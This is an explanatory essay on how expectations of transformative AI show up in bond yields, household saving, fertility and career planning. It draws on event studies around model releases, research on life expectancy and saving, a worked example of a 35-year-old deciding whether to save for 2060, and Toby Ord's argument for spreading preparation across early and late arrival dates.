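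The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits rather than the AI boom for high long-term interest rates. AI shares fell sharply in the week of the November elections, when investors began to worry about stricter rules for data centres. Brooks reasoned that long-term rates should have fallen too if the AI boom had been holding them up. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the yield that investors expect on ten-year bonds a decade from now did not. One week is limited evidence, though, and investors who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s had little reason to change their minds because of stricter data-centre rules.

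The ten-year real interest rate rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to Treasury figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 during that period, on 10 November. We cannot tell from this rise alone whether the new forecasts caused it, because ten central banks, including the Federal Reserve, were also planning to raise rates in December, according to MarketWatch's *Bond yields are flashing the warning that preceded the 2008 crash* (2026).

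Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate the causes over a longer period. They studied the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would remain once temporary shocks had faded. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three-day periods around different kinds of news. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. They call the rise a puzzle. Their results don't support the idea that AI news has been driving rates up, though their method would miss investors who changed their minds about AI slowly between releases.

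### Why yields fall when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a more detailed study, found the same fall. It examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks, although by the simple formula they should have risen.

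Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the fall could be due to chance by drawing random dates 5,000 times and measuring the same changes around them. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, falls this large would happen by chance roughly one time in 25, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days either side, the figure was about one in eight. A different test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave weaker results. The fall is probably real, but the analysis covers only 30 release dates, half of them in 2025.

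They also sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The date moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only when the date moved earlier. So bond prices seem to respond to how fast AI is progressing, which is evidence that some investors take the larger possibilities seriously.

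Those investors' beliefs are much harder to infer. In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. Neither is easy to accept. Over 30 releases, the drop in the yearly chance would total almost three points, so investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 3%, which is hard to reconcile with real rates near 1.6% in 2022.

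Other explanations don't depend on such beliefs. The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI greatly benefits the people who own it and leaves others less secure. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. Households that fear losing their wages buy government bonds for safety, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. In another explanation, AI's gains go to rich people who save most of what they earn. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer to hold.

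Yields may also depend on who owns the technology. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the study covers only a small number of events.

The answer depends heavily on a model's assumptions. Maresca's earlier model, described in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine their share of what it produces, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. If sensible models can give either answer, nobody can infer from the level of interest rates when transformative AI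 will arrive.

### What people do when they expect to die sooner

Market prices combine many motives, so evidence about individuals is also useful. The nearest precedent for fear of AI is fear of nuclear war, and the economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett studied its effect on saving. Chow and colleagues reviewed the few papers on the subject and report that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict during the Cold War saved less. They also cite a study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that shares did worse for companies headquartered in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit.

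Chow and colleagues think, with good reason, that this research has severe limitations as a guide to extinction. A person with an insecure job may be both more fearful and less able to save, so comparing fearful people with calm ones does not show that fear caused the difference in saving. People could also hope to survive a nuclear war. Expecting to die is a reason to save less, but expecting to live through a disaster is a reason to save more, and the studies can measure only the net effect.

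Research on illness gives cleaner evidence, because people's own choices don't cause the change in life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

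So people plan over a shorter period when they are convinced they have less time. The Huntington's result is the most relevant to a student who expects an AI catastrophe, but that belief should usually have a weaker effect because a forecast is far less certain than a genetic test. The effect could also be stronger, because somebody with Huntington's may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that reason to save.

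### Work, family and worry

Polls show that many people expect AI to affect their jobs, but that doesn't mean they have changed their plans. American workers in Anthropic's August survey thought AI would be able to do an average of 28% of their work by 2030. Someone who believes that has reason to learn new skills, but little reason to abandon a profession or stop paying into a pension. Pew found that nearly three-quarters of Americans under 30 expect fewer jobs. That is more worrying for students, but it doesn't help them choose a degree, because most of those young people expect fewer jobs in general.

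Most personal accounts come from people who think about AI full-time. In *A personal letter on transformative AI* (April 2026), George Rosenfeld told his family and friends that his views about AI increasingly guided his emotions, decisions, hopes and fears. He works on catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and had moved into the field without technical training. He described regular waves of stress, urgency and disbelief, and said it felt "strange, and lonely" to hold such views without sharing them. Writing the letter had helped with that feeling.

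Rosenfeld thinks humanity will probably avoid the worst outcomes, and he suggests learning more, talking to people, contacting politicians or working on the problem. One letter cannot show how common his feelings are. It fits with the experiment by Menon and Zhang, in which reading an early date did little to increase worry about jobs, because Rosenfeld's feelings came after he had spent several years with the arguments and watched his own cautious predictions fail.

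Decisions about having children depend less on when advanced AI arrives than on what it does. People who expect a good outcome have no reason to wait, however soon it comes. For those who fear a bad one, the decision depends on how likely it is and how they value the years before it. If a catastrophe came in 2040, a child born in 2027 would have lived for about 13 years. Some people would see that as a reason not to have the child and others would not, and no forecast can settle that disagreement. People can also change their pension payments every year as the evidence improves, but those who wait for better evidence before having children may become too old to have them.

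### Whether a 35-year-old should save for 2060

A woman of 35 could spend $1,000 this year or save it until 2060, when she will be 69. At a real return of 3% a year, roughly what long-term US inflation-linked bonds paid in late 2026, the money would grow to about $2,730 in today's prices.

She imagines three kinds of future. In the first, her savings are worthless because she has died, somebody has taken them, or everyone is so rich that money no longer matters. In the second, life goes on much as it does now, and she has $2,730. In the third, AI has taken over most paid work and investments have done extremely well, so she has $10,000, which she needs because she has no wage. For simplicity, a dollar is assumed to be worth as much to her as it is today in any future where money is useful.

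| Her outlook | Savings worthless | Much as now | Far more valuable | Average value of $1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 10% | 85% | 5% | $2,800 |
| Very uncertain | 30% | 60% | 10% | $2,600 |
| Upheaval likely | 70% | 20% | 10% | $1,500 |
| Catastrophe nearly certain | 90% | 8% | 2% | $400 |

Saving is worth more than spending in every row but the last. Even if she ignores the possibility that her savings become far more valuable, saving is worthwhile as long as the chance that they become worthless is below about 63%. In the third row, saving comes out ahead only because of a one-in-ten chance that savings become far more valuable, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the value of saving. Someone reluctant to rely on such a small chance could reasonably spend the money instead.

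The table applies to the first dollars she saves. Each further dollar she saves means giving up something she values more, so even a strong belief in upheaval should lead her to save less rather than stop saving. Suppose σ is 1 and she would normally spend half of a $1,000 bonus now and save half for 2060. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that savings will be worthless, she should save about $410 instead of $500. At 50% she should save about $330, and at 70% about $230.

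The calculation leaves out things that may matter more than the exact odds. If her employer added 50 cents to each dollar she saves, the break-even chance that her savings become worthless would rise from 63% to 76%. If she loses her job to AI in 2034, she won't be able to draw on a pension until her sixties, so she might keep more of her savings where she can reach them. If she saves nothing because she expects an early catastrophe and it doesn't come, she will be 69 with few ways to make up the shortfall.

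Her choice of investments also matters, because long-term bonds would do badly in a boom. If real interest rates jumped from 3% to 11%, a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at the end would lose almost nine-tenths of its market value. She would still get the promised sum at maturity, but it would be small compared with other people's incomes by then.

Shares in AI companies might do better in futures where AI takes a worker's job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI wrote except for the preface, models these shares as insurance against being displaced by AI. Such insurance makes more sense for a translator than for an AI engineer, whose salary already depends on the same companies. It is also unreliable, because investors cannot buy AI businesses that remain private, today's leading companies may not stay ahead, and no share pays out after human extinction. Chow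 and colleagues add that even fast growth could lower share prices, because it comes with higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today.

### Planning for early and late dates

People who want to influence how AI turns out have to choose a date to plan for too. Toby Ord, whose median is 2038, told Wiblin that work aimed at the next few years has advantages because it is more concrete, fewer people are doing it, and it prepares for the period when society would be least ready. Timing also favours this work, since people can turn to later dates if AI has not arrived by 2032, but they cannot go back and prepare for 2028.

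Ord accepts the advantages but rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. Treaties, institutions and political movements can take a decade to build, so people who want them ready by 2038 must start now. His example is a European alternative to American AI. If transformative AI is two years away, Europe has no time to build one, but if it is ten years away, this could be the most important project of all. He also worries that people in a hurry will give up their principles to please whichever politicians or companies currently lead, though others may well have replaced them by the time it matters.

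Ord proposes a portfolio in which different people specialise in different dates. A rough example shows why neither extreme works. Suppose 100 people are preparing for AI, and there is a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, which is close to Ord's estimate in March. Suppose also that the value of adding one person to a task is the chance that the task will matter divided by the number already doing it, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

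- If 5 people prepare for an early date and 95 for a late one, the next person does almost five times as much good on the early date.
- If 50 prepare for each, the next person does four times as much good on the late date.
- If 20 prepare for the early date and 80 for the late one, the next person does equally well on either.

So preparing for an early date can deserve more effort than it gets even if that date is unlikely, though the case for adding people weakens as more join. Someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 60% should want a very different split, so the disagreement over dates still matters to anyone choosing a career in the field. The example also assumes that failure would be equally bad at either date. If an early arrival would be more dangerous because nobody was ready, preparing for it would deserve more than 20 people.

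Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stay flexible and to wait for the relevant evidence before making each decision, and households can use some of this advice. They think changes for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but safety measures have to respond to what AI can do. The 35-year-old could decide now to cut her pension payments, retrain or move money only if pay in her occupation starts to fall. She can reverse most of those choices within a year or two, but dropping out of a degree or spending a whole pension is much harder to undo.
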